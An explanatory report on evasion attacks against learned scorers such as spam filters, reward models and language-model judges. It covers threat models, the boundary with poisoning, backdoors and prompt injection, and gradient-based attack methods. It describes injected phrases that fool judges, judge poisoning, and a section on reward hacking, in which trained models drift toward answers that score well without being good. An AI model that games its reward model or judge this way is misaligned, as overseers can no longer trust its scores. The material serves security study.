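# Evasion attacks on learned evaluation systems

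## What is an evasion attack, and what is a learned evaluation system?

An evasion attack is a deliberate change to an input, made after a machine-learning model has been trained, that causes the model to misjudge that input. The altered input is called an adversarial example. The attacker does not change the model or its training data. For example, a spammer might add harmless words to an advertisement so that a mail filter lets it through, or a student might pad an essay with phrases that an automatic grader happens to reward. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classes evasion as an integrity violation, meaning that the system works against its intended purpose and in the attacker's favour.

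This report covers attacks on learned scorers, which are trained models whose output (a number, a label or a preference) people use as a verdict on the input. Here s(x) is the scorer's output on an input x, and q(x) is the input's true quality, the property that the scorer's owner wants to measure and that a careful human or an exact check would establish. For a spam filter, q is whether the message is spam, and for an essay grader, it is how good the essay is. Developers usually fit s to examples where q is already known, then rely on s to track q on inputs that nobody has checked.

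An evasion attack turns an input x into a new input x′, changing the score s without a change in quality q that justifies the new score. The definition doesn't require q to stay constant, because few changes leave quality exactly the same. For example, padding an essay may make it slightly worse while raising its score. Rewriting the essay to improve it is not an attack, because q rises along with s.

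People build s because q takes a lot of effort to measure. Image researchers can avoid measuring q by using pairs of pictures that no human can tell apart, since the right answer must be the same for both. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the standard example, in which a network labels a photograph "panda" but gives a wrong label to a second photograph that looks identical to the human eye. This method doesn't work for text, because a reader can see every added word. Anyone who reports a successful attack on an essay grader therefore has to show separately that the essay did not get better.

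### Kinds of learned scorer

The simplest learned evaluation system is a classifier with a threshold, such as a spam filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, describe the common filters of the time as a list of word weights and a threshold. Words that occur mostly in spam have positive weights, and words that occur mostly in legitimate mail have negative ones. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the sum exceeds the threshold. In a naive Bayes filter, then the most popular type, each weight is the logarithm of the ratio of the word's frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail, and the sum is the log-odds that the message is spam.

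To compare filters, Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam scored one point above the threshold. On that scale, adding twenty innocent words with weights of −0.05 each brings a typical blocked spam down to the threshold without changing the advertisement itself.

Most classifiers get their yes-or-no answer from a number like this. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) writes the number as a function g(x), and the label depends only on whether g(x) is above or below a threshold.

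A grader on a scale outputs its score directly. One example is a program that has learned from teachers' marks to give school essays a score from 1 to 6. A learned quality metric does the same for a machine's output. It might score a compressed photograph by how good viewers would find it, so that engineers can compare two compression methods without assembling a panel of viewers.

Reward models score the answers of language models. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, define a reward model as a function that takes a problem and a response, sometimes with extra material such as a reference answer, and typically returns a single number. They contrast reward models with rule-based checkers, which run code against tests or compare a result with a known solution. These checkers are not learned, and they work only where someone can write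 a rule. No rule can determine which of two chatbot replies to a request for a dinner recipe is better, so developers ask people to pick one, then train a reward model on their choices.

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out in detail. Each answer y has a score r(y), and the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is

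P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))] = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Developers train the model on pairs of answers in which a person chose one and rejected the other, adjusting the model to minimize the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

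The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a given prompt leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged, so a reward of 7 means nothing on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that a reward model is a proxy built from comparisons, not an absolute measuring device. The model can learn only the distinctions that those comparisons contain.

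A process reward model scores each step of a piece of reasoning, much as a maths teacher marks each line of working. The typical labels are −1 for an incorrect step, 0 for a neutral one and 1 for a correct one. Lambert points out that the label records whether the step is correct, not whether the solution is on the right path. An outcome reward model gives one verdict on the whole solution. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), step scores give denser feedback than a verdict on the final answer, but the data are harder to collect.

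The last type is the language-model judge, a general language model prompted to evaluate a text. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a function of the samples under evaluation and a context, which holds the instructions, the criteria and perhaps some worked examples. A hotel chain could use a judge to score a reply to a complaint on a scale of 1 to 10, pick the better of two draft replies, or rank three or more. It could also ask whether a reply states the refund policy correctly, which makes the judge a verifier with a yes-or-no output. Some judges have had extra training for the work, but a prompt alone is enough to make one.

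The boundary with reward models is unclear. Liu and colleagues include "generative" reward models, which write a critique of the answer before scoring it.

People usually vet a judge by measuring how often it agrees with human raters. This is a reasonable test on ordinary text but a weak guide to how the judge handles text written to mislead it. Biggio and colleagues made the same criticism of standard accuracy tests for classifiers long before language-model judges existed.

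### Lowering suspicion, raising quality

A spammer wants a low score from a filter that measures suspicion, while a job applicant wants a high score from an automatic screener that reads application letters. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) already listed examples of both aims, with spammers trying to get past filters and webmasters manipulating pages and links to inflate their search rankings.

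Biggio and colleagues define the attacker's problem as finding the x′ that minimises g(x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε, where d measures the distance between the original and the altered input and ε is the most the attacker may change. An attacker who wants to raise a quality score s instead can set g = −s, so any method that solves one problem also solves the other. To win a comparison, the attacker minimises the rival's lead, r(y₂) − r(y₁).

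Rearranging the Bradley–Terry formula shows that the difference in reward, r(y₁) − r(y₂), is the log-odds that the judge prefers y₁. The total in a naive Bayes filter is also a log-odds, that of spam. A phrase that raises an answer's reward by one point therefore multiplies the odds that the judge prefers it by about 2.7, and a word with an unscaled weight of −1 divides the odds of spam by the same factor.

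Attacks differ in how much the attacker has to preserve. Dalvi and colleagues note that a spammer will not alter a message so much that it no longer helps to sell the product. Malware that no longer runs is likewise useless to its author. Someone who wants a high mark for an empty essay has no such content to preserve, and so has more room to make changes. The score the attacker needs also differs. An attacker must get past a fixed threshold to evade a filter and beat a rival's score to win a comparison, while on a grading scale any gain may be worth having.

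### Budget, access and aim

The change from x to x′ is the perturbation, and the limit ε is the perturbation budget. How to measure distance depends on the application. For spam, Biggio and colleagues suggest counting the words that the attacker alters, so that distance reflects effort or cost. For images, researchers often limit the largest change to any single pixel, or the overall change across all pixels. Dalvi and colleagues assigned a cost to each change, rather than setting a fixed limit, and assumed that the attacker gives up when the total cost exceeds the gain.

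An attacker who makes only the smallest change that works risks being caught, because the owner can catch an input that only just crosses the threshold by moving the threshold slightly. It is safer to use the whole budget of allowed changes so that the input is misjudged by a wide margin. The smallest change does show how unstable a model is, but many people also take it to be the definition of an adversarial example. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) calls this the main misconception about evasion, and that seems right.

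Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs, and sometimes cannot do even that. Vassilev and colleagues use "gray-box" for the cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's design but not its parameters. White-box access is a strong assumption, which they say is made mainly to test a system against the worst case. An attacker who cannot inspect the target may build a surrogate model, prepare the attack on it, and hope that the attack transfers, meaning that the same input also misleads the target.

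Biggio and Roli observe that even a black-box attacker knows what the system is for and must have some idea of what it examines. Their example is a malware detector that watches programs as they run. Adding code that never executes will have no effect on it.

Finally, attacks can be targeted or untargeted. In a targeted attack on an image classifier, the attacker wants one particular wrong label, while in an untargeted attack any wrong label will do. If there are only two labels, the two aims are the same. For a scorer that outputs a number, the nearest equivalent to a targeted attack is an attempt to get a particular score. (Biggio and Roli say "error-specific" and "error-generic", because other authors use "targeted" for attacks on a particular user or sample.) A threat model is a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and powers, and a claim that a scorer is robust means little without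 one.

### From spam filters to AI-written text

Vassilev and colleagues trace early evasion work back to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li, but the continuous history starts with spam. The programmer Paul Graham, an early advocate of statistical filters, reported in *So Far, So Good* (August 2003) that spam designed to get past them had begun to appear. He saw only two ways to do it, adding more good words or using fewer bad ones. At a spam conference at MIT in 2004, John Graham-Cumming described two attempts on his own filter, which he later summarised in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006). Adding random words got only 0.04% of messages delivered. He then sent 10,000 messages with random words to a single user, tracked which ones arrived, and trained a second filter on the results to find a small set of words that could get a spam through. Also in 2004, Dalvi and colleagues modelled the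 contest as a formal game in which the attacker knows everything about the filter. Lowd and Meek dropped that assumption in *Adversarial Learning* (2005) and studied how much an attacker can learn by probing. In their experiments, adding 150 good words or fewer got half of the blocked spam past either of two filters without any feedback, and 30 were enough when the attacker could send test messages.

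In 2013 two groups independently extended evasion to neural networks. Biggio and colleagues, who came from computer security, wanted to know whether more complex classifiers would resist attacks that defeated simple ones, and found that they did not. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues wanted to understand what image networks had learned. By Biggio and Roli's account, they looked for the smallest change that would alter an image's label and expected the object or its background to change visibly. They found an almost imperceptible change for each image they tried, and many of the altered images also misled networks with different designs or training data. Their paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), introduced the term "adversarial examples". Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that linear classifiers have the same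 problem, although many readers took it for a flaw peculiar to deep networks. The spam filters of 2004 were linear classifiers. From around 2022 developers used reward models to train language models, and language models then came into use as judges, which gave attackers a new kind of scorer to mislead. For a survey of the security of such judges in April 2026, Al Masoud and colleagues screened 863 works and selected 45 for detailed review, including a 2024 study by Raina and colleagues of how well language models withstand attacks when they assess text.

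## How does evasion differ from other attacks and failures?

Vassilev and colleagues first sort attacks on machine learning by whether the system is predictive or generative. Predictive AI assigns a label or a number to an input, as a spam filter does, while generative AI produces text, images or other content. They then classify each attack by the stage of the model's life cycle when it occurs and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

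Attacks happen either during training or during deployment, when the finished model handles new inputs. An attacker may want to violate integrity (make the system produce wrong outputs that suit the attacker), availability (stop other people from using the system) or privacy (obtain confidential information about the model or its training data). Generative systems add a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around the owner's limits on what the system may produce.

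Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities. Five of these are actions an attacker may be able to take, which are changing the training data, the model's parameters, the learning algorithm's source code, or the inputs at deployment, and submitting queries and reading the results. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction that applies when an attacker can supply training examples but cannot choose their labels.

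Evasion is an integrity violation at deployment in which the attacker needs to control only the input. This is true of both white-box and black-box evasion attacks, which differ in what the attacker knows about the system. Poisoning and privacy attacks also come in white-box and black-box versions, so the attacker's knowledge does not distinguish evasion from them.

Biggio and Roli use an older pair of terms for the same division. An attack is "causative" if the attacker can manipulate both training and test data, and "exploratory" if they can manipulate only test data. They also define an integrity violation as one that leaves normal operation intact. This makes evasion hard to notice, because the filter's accuracy on ordinary mail does not fall.

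### Poisoning and backdoors

In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes with training. The innocent words that help a spammer to evade a filter can also serve to poison one. Vassilev and colleagues describe a 2008 attack in which Nelson and colleagues put long runs of such words into messages that the filter would later learn from as examples of spam. The filter came to treat those words as signs of spam and blocked more legitimate mail. Attacks of this sort usually show up in standard accuracy figures. (The "Bayesian poisoning" in the title of Graham-Cumming's article is mostly evasion in this vocabulary, since the added words were meant to get a message past the filter as it stood.)

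That example is data poisoning. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model's parameters directly. Most of these attacks target federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and send their updates to a central server. A company that downloads a model from an outside supplier runs a similar risk.

Evasion and poisoning are harder to distinguish when a scorer keeps learning from its inputs. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to shift its spam filter so that other malicious mail would get through later. Each email was an ordinary input when it arrived and later became a training example.

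In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants training examples that pair a trigger, such as a small patch in a picture or a rare word in a text, with the verdict the attacker wants. After deployment, the attacker puts the trigger into new inputs to get that verdict. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data, although an attacker who controls the source code can plant a backdoor through the code instead. Language-model judges are vulnerable too. Al Masoud and colleagues report an experiment by Tong and colleagues in which poisoning 1% of a judge's training data tripled the score of the attacker's model.

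A backdoor trigger can look just like a universal perturbation, which is one fixed change that misleads a scorer on most inputs. Someone installed the trigger, while a universal perturbation exploits a weakness left by ordinary training. Examining the finished model may not reveal which of the two it contains. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features without further assumptions about the attack. A developer who downloads a reward model and finds a phrase that always earns a high score may never learn whether someone put the weakness there.

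### Attacks that need no wrong verdict

Model extraction, membership inference and energy-latency attacks can all succeed even if the model judges every input correctly.

In model extraction, the attacker queries a model to learn its design or parameters. Extraction is often a step towards other attacks, since a good copy can serve as a surrogate for evasion. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, did something close to this with classifiers that detect malicious network traffic. They trained a small neural network to imitate each target's output probabilities until the two agreed on about 98–99% of unaltered inputs. Then they computed perturbations using the imitation and tried them on the target. Building the imitation resembles extraction, but the evasion attack happens only when the altered input reaches the target.

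In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Training reduces a model's error on the examples it learns from, so in one common method, due to Yeom and colleagues, the attacker computes the model's error on the record and guesses "member" if it is below a threshold, such as the average error on training examples. A correct guess can itself be harmful. For example, if the model came from a study of patients with a rare disease, membership reveals a diagnosis.

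In an energy-latency attack, the attacker submits inputs that take an unusually large amount of computation. This slows the system down and raises its energy use, but the verdict may still be correct.

The table follows the definitions of Vassilev and colleagues and gives the usual requirements for each attack.

| Attack | Stage | Goal | What the attacker must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Deployment | Integrity | Change the input |
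| Data poisoning | Training | Integrity or availability | Add or alter training data |
| Model poisoning | Training | Integrity or availability | Change the model's parameters |
| Backdoor | Training, then deployment | Integrity | Alter training data and later inputs |
| Model extraction | Deployment | Privacy | Submit queries |
| Membership inference | Deployment | Privacy | Submit queries |
| Energy-latency | Deployment | Availability | Submit queries |

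### Scorers that read examples and instructions during use

Dividing attacks by stage works well if a model learns first and classifies afterwards, but some newer models do both at once. Nassiri and colleagues tested two of these, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, which take a table of labelled rows as input along with the new row to classify. Corrupting the labelled rows is very like poisoning, but it happens at deployment.

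In their experiments, the table had 2,000 labelled rows. On one of the two datasets, planting a trigger in just 10 of them made TabPFN-2.5 classify as harmless 96% of malicious rows carrying the trigger, and TabICL 99.7%. Flipping labels without a trigger had much less effect. With 20% of the labels flipped, TabPFN-2.5 was still 98.9% accurate on ordinary rows, and TabICL was 88.2% accurate. Neither poisoning attack affected the comparison model, XGBoost, a conventional classifier trained beforehand on clean data, because it did not use the corrupted table. Evasion, however, worked against all three models.

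The same kind of attack can target the context that a language-model judge reads with each item. In their survey, Al Masoud and colleagues describe work by Ding and colleagues, who edited only the scoring rubric. The edit reduced a judge's accuracy on harmlessness questions by up to 27.9%, while the judge still did well on the benchmark used to check the rubric. The survey lists this as a training-time attack, although the edit doesn't change the judge's parameters.

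Classifying attacks by what the attacker changes is more useful than classifying them by when the change happens. Evasion changes the item being judged, while poisoned data, planted examples and edited rubrics change the judge. Al Masoud and colleagues report a similar distinction from Maloyan and Namiot's work, between attacks by whoever wrote the submitted content and attacks on the judge's system prompt. Only the first kind could count as evasion.

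### Evasion or prompt injection?

Prompt injection attacks exploit the way applications combine untrusted input with a prompt written by a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. A language model receives both as one stream of text, so it may treat part of the input as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, an old attack in which a database runs commands that someone typed into a form. The injection is "indirect" if the text comes from a third party's document rather than from the user.

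Vassilev and colleagues list evasion under predictive AI and prompt injection under generative AI. They mention that generative models can perform predictive tasks such as sentiment analysis, but their index of attacks on generative AI has no entry for evasion. A language-model judge is a generative model used for a predictive task, so an essay that misleads it without giving it any instruction has no obvious place in that index.

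One argument for calling all attacks on judges prompt injection is that the text comes from an outsider. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) makes this point about grant applications, which are the kind of third-party document that indirect injection exploits. Usage also supports the label. The security organisation OWASP wrote in an older version of its guide, *2. Threats through use*, that fooling a generative model with crafted input is usually called direct prompt injection, not evasion. OWASP's August 2026 list, as summarised on the software vendor Respan's page *OWASP LLM Top 10*, defines prompt injection as input that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Every successful attack on a judge fits that definition, but this breadth is a problem because a made-up statistic and an outright command get the same name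 even though they work differently.

The argument for "evasion" is that the attacker, like a spammer, gets the wrong verdict they want by changing only the input. The same misleading text might work on a reward model that outputs a number and was never meant to carry out instructions. OWASP has moved some way towards this view. Its *2. Input threats* lists evasion ("bypassing decisions") alongside prompt injection ("manipulating behaviour of GenAI systems"). Another version of the guide, with the Japanese title *2. 使用による脅威* ("threats through use"), gives the example of someone who changes a few words to get an offensive message past a forum's filter. Although the filter uses a large language model, the guide classifies the case as evasion and reserves "prompt injection" for manipulative instructions.

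The terms are far from settled. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, found that the classifications by NIST, OWASP and MITRE ATLAS (a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems) share little beyond the split between direct and indirect injection. None of the more than 20 public datasets it covers uses a standard set of categories. Al Masoud and colleagues classify the same attack, in which Raina and colleagues appended short phrases to texts, as a "universal adversarial attack" in their summary table and as prompt injection in their discussion.

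Knowing how an attacker found a text does not help much in distinguishing evasion from other attacks. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), a taxonomy of attacks on language models, gives the example of GCG, an automated search for adversarial strings. GCG's output might be a prompt injection, a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to produce forbidden content) or an obfuscation attack, so the taxonomy classifies the method and the output separately.

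A workable test is whether the text presents misleading evidence or issues an instruction. A false claim that "three independent referees checked this proof" is misleading evidence, while "award this proof ten out of ten" is an instruction. *Too Easily Fooled?* (2025), a study of instructions hidden in exam files, attributes the success of such attacks to the same mechanism that lets language models follow instructions. *DICE* (2026) describes the same boundary in terms of content that is meant to serve as evidence but instead influences how an application handles a request.

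Applying the test sometimes requires knowing the context as well as the wording. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." The sentence is a legitimate command if the user has asked the system to carry out the document's instructions, but just part of the content if the user has asked for a summary. The same applies in grading, where "award ten marks for a correct proof" is legitimate in the teacher's marking scheme but an injection in a student's answer.

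Strings that make no sense to a reader are harder to classify, because they neither state evidence nor give a recognisable instruction. One could test them by reversing the scale, so that 10 becomes the worst mark. A string that acts like the instruction "output 10" should still produce a 10, while one that makes the text seem better should now produce a low mark. This is only a rough check, because a string that acts like the instruction "judge this favourably" would also produce a low mark.

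Prompt injection and evasion overlap. An injected instruction that causes a wrong verdict is also an evasion attack in the broad sense, but other injections, such as those that make a model leak private data, do not involve verdicts. The distinction matters for defence. Training a judge to ignore commands in submitted text may stop "award ten out of ten", but it does not protect against an invented referee's report, which contains no command.

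### Reward hacking

Developers often use a scorer to train another model, adjusting that model so that its answers score higher. Sometimes the model learns to give answers that score well without being good. This is called reward hacking, and it can happen without anyone intending it or even knowing that the scorer has a flaw.

An evasion attacker searches for a high score among the altered versions of one input. Training instead adjusts the parameters θ of a model that produces answers x, and looks for

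max over θ of the average of s(x), with x drawn from the model's answers.

Evasion and training against a learned scorer both raise the score s, and neither measures the true quality q. An attacker needs only one input that works, while training changes the whole range of answers a model gives, so a small flaw in the scorer can affect most of them.

The same text can result from evasion or reward hacking. Al Masoud and colleagues report that Zhao and colleagues found judges accepting trivial inputs such as "Thought process:" as correct answers, at rates reaching 80% or more. The judge makes the same mistake whether a person submits that phrase to get a mark, which is evasion, or a model drifts towards it in training because the judge keeps rewarding it, which is reward hacking. The distinction is less clear if the model being trained can reason about how its answers are scored, because it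 is then harder to argue that the model did not intend the error.

### Noise, unfamiliar inputs and known biases

Random noise, such as static in a recording, can also change a scorer's verdict. Tests for noise measure how often a random change of a given size causes a wrong verdict, while tests for evasion check whether any change of that size does. A scorer can do well on the first test and badly on the second.

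An attack experiment therefore needs a comparison with random noise. Nassiri and colleagues measured how often a calculated perturbation changed a correct verdict, then repeated the test with random changes under the same budget. For XGBoost, on data from internet-connected devices, the calculated perturbation changed 64.7% of verdicts at the largest budget and random noise changed 26.1%, so most of the effect came from the choice of direction.

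The results for TabICL on the other dataset were quite different. At the smallest budget the attack beat noise by 35 percentage points, but at the largest it did so by only 0.6. A high attack success rate there mainly means that the model is fragile. (The researchers let the attack change every feature freely, so some of the altered rows may not correspond to any traffic that a real attacker could send.)

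Distribution shift can also cause errors without an attacker. It occurs when the inputs come from different conditions than the training data, as when a school uses a grader trained on teenagers' essays to mark work by adults. Vassilev and colleagues point out that adversarial examples can come from inside or outside the training distribution, so a check for unusual inputs would miss some attacks. It would also flag innocent people who write in an unusual way.

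Known biases also differ from evasion, because they are regular tendencies of the scorer on ordinary inputs. A judge that favours long answers will reward a wordy writer who is unaware of the preference. Padding an answer to exploit that preference is evasion. Some biases are harder to exploit. Al Masoud and colleagues mention position bias, in which the order of two answers affects which one wins. The author of an answer cannot use that bias without some control over the order.

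### Honest improvement aimed at the score

A change made to get a higher score is not an attack if the quality of the work rises with the score. Students write with the marking criteria in mind, for example, and job applicants revise their letters to suit the employer.

Many changes improve a text slightly but raise its score much more than the improvement warrants. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), a robustness study of language-model judges, adds a separate module that compares an answer's content before and after the attack, to distinguish manipulation of the judgement from the effect of a real change in quality. This check depends on the module's accuracy, and if the module is itself a learned model, the text that misled the judge may mislead it too.

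Lying can also be hard to distinguish from evasion. An applicant who adds the words "project management" to a letter may be reporting a real skill or inventing one, and the text is identical in both cases. Inventing a skill is fraud, but it would also fool a careful human reader who had only the letter, so it reveals little about the learned scorer in particular. A much clearer case of evasion is a letter full of keywords that the screener ranks first but a human would dismiss at once.

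### When intent matters

Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as deliberate interference, which excludes ordinary inaccuracy. Intent helps predict how often an error will occur. Random noise triggers a weakness only occasionally, whereas an attacker who finds one can exploit it every day and tell other people about it. Intent also affects blame, since a university might discipline a student who planted a phrase to fool the grader but has no reason to punish one whose natural style happens to score well.

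Checking whether a scorer is reliable on a given input requires only the input and its true quality. An engineer can run a badly overrated essay through the grader again and study the error without knowing who wrote the essay or why. Identifying a prompt injection does require knowing someone's intentions, but Chang and colleagues judge this by what the system's user wanted it to do, along with the system's own policies.

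## How does an attacker find an input that misleads the scorer?

Most methods try to solve the optimisation problem from the first section. With x⁰ for the original input and d_max for the budget, as Biggio and colleagues write them, the attacker has to

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max.

The threshold here is 0, so an input gets through if g(x) is below 0.

An attacker can try every permitted x only when the problem is tiny. If a filter counts how often each of 100 words appears, and the attacker may add up to ten words, there are about 47 trillion ways to do so. Attack methods look for a good x while checking far fewer candidates, and the choice of method depends mostly on how much of g the attacker can see.

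### A linear filter, worked by hand

Suppose a spam filter counts three words in each message and computes

g(x) = 0.8a − 0.5b − 0.2c − 1,

where a is the number of times "prize" occurs, b the number for "meeting" and c the number for "regards". A message with the counts (4, 1, 0) scores 3.2 − 0.5 − 0 − 1 = 1.7, so the filter blocks it. The spammer needs the word "prize" for the advertisement, and will therefore only add words.

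Each extra "meeting" lowers the score by 0.5, and each "regards" lowers it by 0.2. Adding "meeting" three times brings the score to 0.2, and adding it a fourth time brings it to −0.3, which gets the message through. An attacker limited to three added words cannot succeed, because no other word lowers the score by more than "meeting" does.

If the filter ignores "meeting" after the third occurrence, b cannot exceed 3. The spammer can then add only two that count, which lowers the score to 0.7, and must also add "regards". Three of those lower the score to 0.1, and a fourth lowers it to −0.1. The attack now needs six added words instead of four.

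If every addition uses the same amount of the budget, the best attack on any linear scorer is to raise the feature with the most helpful weight to its limit, then start on the next. The best attack depends on the distance measure. Suppose the budget limits the change to each count instead of the total number of added words, and b has no cap. The spammer should then raise both counts as far as the budget allows. Three extra "meeting"s and three extra "regards" lower the score by 1.5 + 0.6 = 2.1, to −0.4. Attacks on images usually have this kind of budget, applied to pixels instead of word counts.

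### Following the gradient

In most modern models, the effect of changing a feature depends on the rest of the input, so the attacker cannot choose the best change from a fixed list of weights. The attacker can instead use the gradient of g at x, written ∇g(x), which gives the rate at which g changes as each feature increases. For the linear filter, the gradient is (0.8, −0.5, −0.2) everywhere, while for a neural network it varies between inputs. Anyone with white-box access can calculate it by backpropagation, which developers also use in training.

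The algorithm that Biggio and colleagues published in 2013 starts at x⁰. At each iteration, it computes the gradient at the current point, scales it to length 1, and takes a step of fixed size in the opposite direction, which lowers g. If the step ends outside the budget, the algorithm moves the point back to the edge of the permitted region. It stops when another step would bring no worthwhile improvement. For features that take only whole numbers, such as word counts, it moves instead to the neighbouring point whose change best matches the direction of the gradient.

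Gradient descent can fail because the gradient describes g only near the current point. The path may end at a local minimum where g is still above 0. It may also lead into a region with hardly any training examples, where training did little to constrain g. An attacker who uses a surrogate model has a particular reason to avoid such regions, since the surrogate and the real target may disagree there.

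Biggio and colleagues therefore added what they call a mimicry term, which pulls the input towards known legitimate samples. The attacker now minimises

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h),

where the xᵢ are n legitimate samples that the attacker has collected. The function k is largest when x coincides with xᵢ and shrinks with distance, and h controls how quickly it shrinks. The number λ sets how much resemblance counts against the score. With λ = 0 the attack is the plain one.

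They showed the effect on images of handwritten digits, attacking a linear classifier trained to tell 3s from 7s. With λ = 0, the altered 3 hardly resembled a 7, but the classifier reliably labelled it as one. With λ = 10, the result looked like a mixture of the two digits. The score fell more slowly with λ = 10 because moving towards real 7s is not the fastest way to lower it. Mimicry therefore uses more of the budget, but makes the attack more likely to work on a model the attacker cannot fully see.

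### The PDF experiment

The main experiment in the 2013 paper tested detectors of malicious PDF files. A PDF contains many objects, such as pages and scripts, and keywords in the file identify their types. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords appeared. Removing an object tends to corrupt the file, but the format allows anyone to append a new version with extra objects, so the attacker was limited to additions, as in the worked example.

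Biggio and colleagues took 500 malicious files from a public collection and 500 benign ones from the web, and randomly split them into equal training and test sets five times. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of benign files. Then they measured the share of malicious files it missed as the number of keywords an attacker could add rose from 0 to 50.

Linear support vector machines, which separate the two classes with the widest possible gap, missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 keyword additions. Like the spammer above, the attack kept adding the keyword with the most helpful weight until that keyword's count reached its cap (100 in this experiment), then moved on to the next.

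The researchers also tested an attacker who knew which keywords the detector counted and what type of model it was, but not its parameters or training data. This attacker trained a surrogate model on 100 files, a fifth of the number used to train the detector, and used the detector's verdicts as labels. Attacks developed on the surrogate worked almost as well as those developed with full knowledge of the detector.

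Neural networks seemed much more robust at first because, for most malicious files, the attack stopped after a few steps without success. Far from the boundary between the classes, g was almost flat, so the gradient was close to zero and gave no useful direction. The mimicry term gave the attack a direction to follow, and with λ = 500 it evaded the networks far more often. On linear detectors, mimicry made the attack worse because the gradient already gave the best direction, and following the mimicry term wasted additions. An observer could easily have mistaken the plain attack's failure on neural networks for robustness, when it was caused by a weakness in the attack method.

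Han and Rubinstein's *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (2017) examines how gradient descent can fail against support vector machines with a radial basis function kernel, which judge an input by its closeness to stored training examples. A parameter γ controls how quickly the influence of each stored example fades with distance. On a toy dataset with two features, models with γ = 100 and γ = 10,000 both classified every test point correctly. Gradient descent moved straight to the boundary of the first model, but on the second it took many more steps or moved away from the boundary, because the model's output was flat across large areas between the stored examples. In tests on handwritten digits and spam, a small decrease in γ abruptly increased the attack's success rate.

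Han and Rubinstein recommend choosing γ carefully as a way to protect the model without reducing accuracy. The PDF result is a reason for caution, since their experiments show resistance to one search method, and misjudged inputs may still lie beyond a flat region. They also found a second problem for the attacker. With three or more classes, lowering the current class's score may also lower the rival's, so the ranking never changes. Their remedy is to follow the gradient of the ratio between the two scores.

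### Three standard attacks on neural networks

The best-known white-box methods come from work on image classifiers, but they apply to any scorer with a gradient. They use the model's loss L(θ, x, y), which measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on an input x with correct label y. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss, and an untargeted attack adjusts x to raise it. To inflate a quality score s(x), an attacker can adjust x to raise s(x) instead of the loss.

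The fast gradient sign method comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It makes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The sign function replaces each positive entry of the gradient with +1 and each negative entry with −1, so every pixel moves by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The attacker then clips any pixel that has left the valid range, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. The sign method needs only one gradient per image, so it is faster than the earlier method of Szegedy and colleagues, who repeatedly solved an optimisation problem for each image to find the right balance between a small change and a wrong label.

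For a linear model with a limit on the change to any one pixel, this single step is the best possible attack, for the same reason that the spammer should raise both counts. In the 2014 paper, a logistic regression model (a linear classifier that outputs a probability) misclassified 1.6% of unaltered 3s and 7s. It misclassified 99% of them when they were altered with ε = 0.25, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The next section discusses what the success of a single step against a neural network suggests about why such inputs exist.

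Networks are not exactly linear, however, and the direction that is best at x may be poor a little further on. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. If the budget limits the change to each pixel, Π clips every pixel to within ε of its original value. The attacker usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and may repeat the search from several others and keep the best result.

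PGD's advantage over a single step depends on the budget. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, compared the two on a small digit classifier that was 98.63% accurate on clean images. At ε = 0.02 the methods were nearly equal, with accuracy falling to 97.67% under the single step and 97.58% under PGD. At ε = 0.15 accuracy was 60.20% under the single step and 32.47% under PGD. At ε = 0.30 the classifier got almost every image wrong under either attack. A tester who tried only the single step at ε = 0.15 would have measured nearly twice the accuracy that the model had under PGD.

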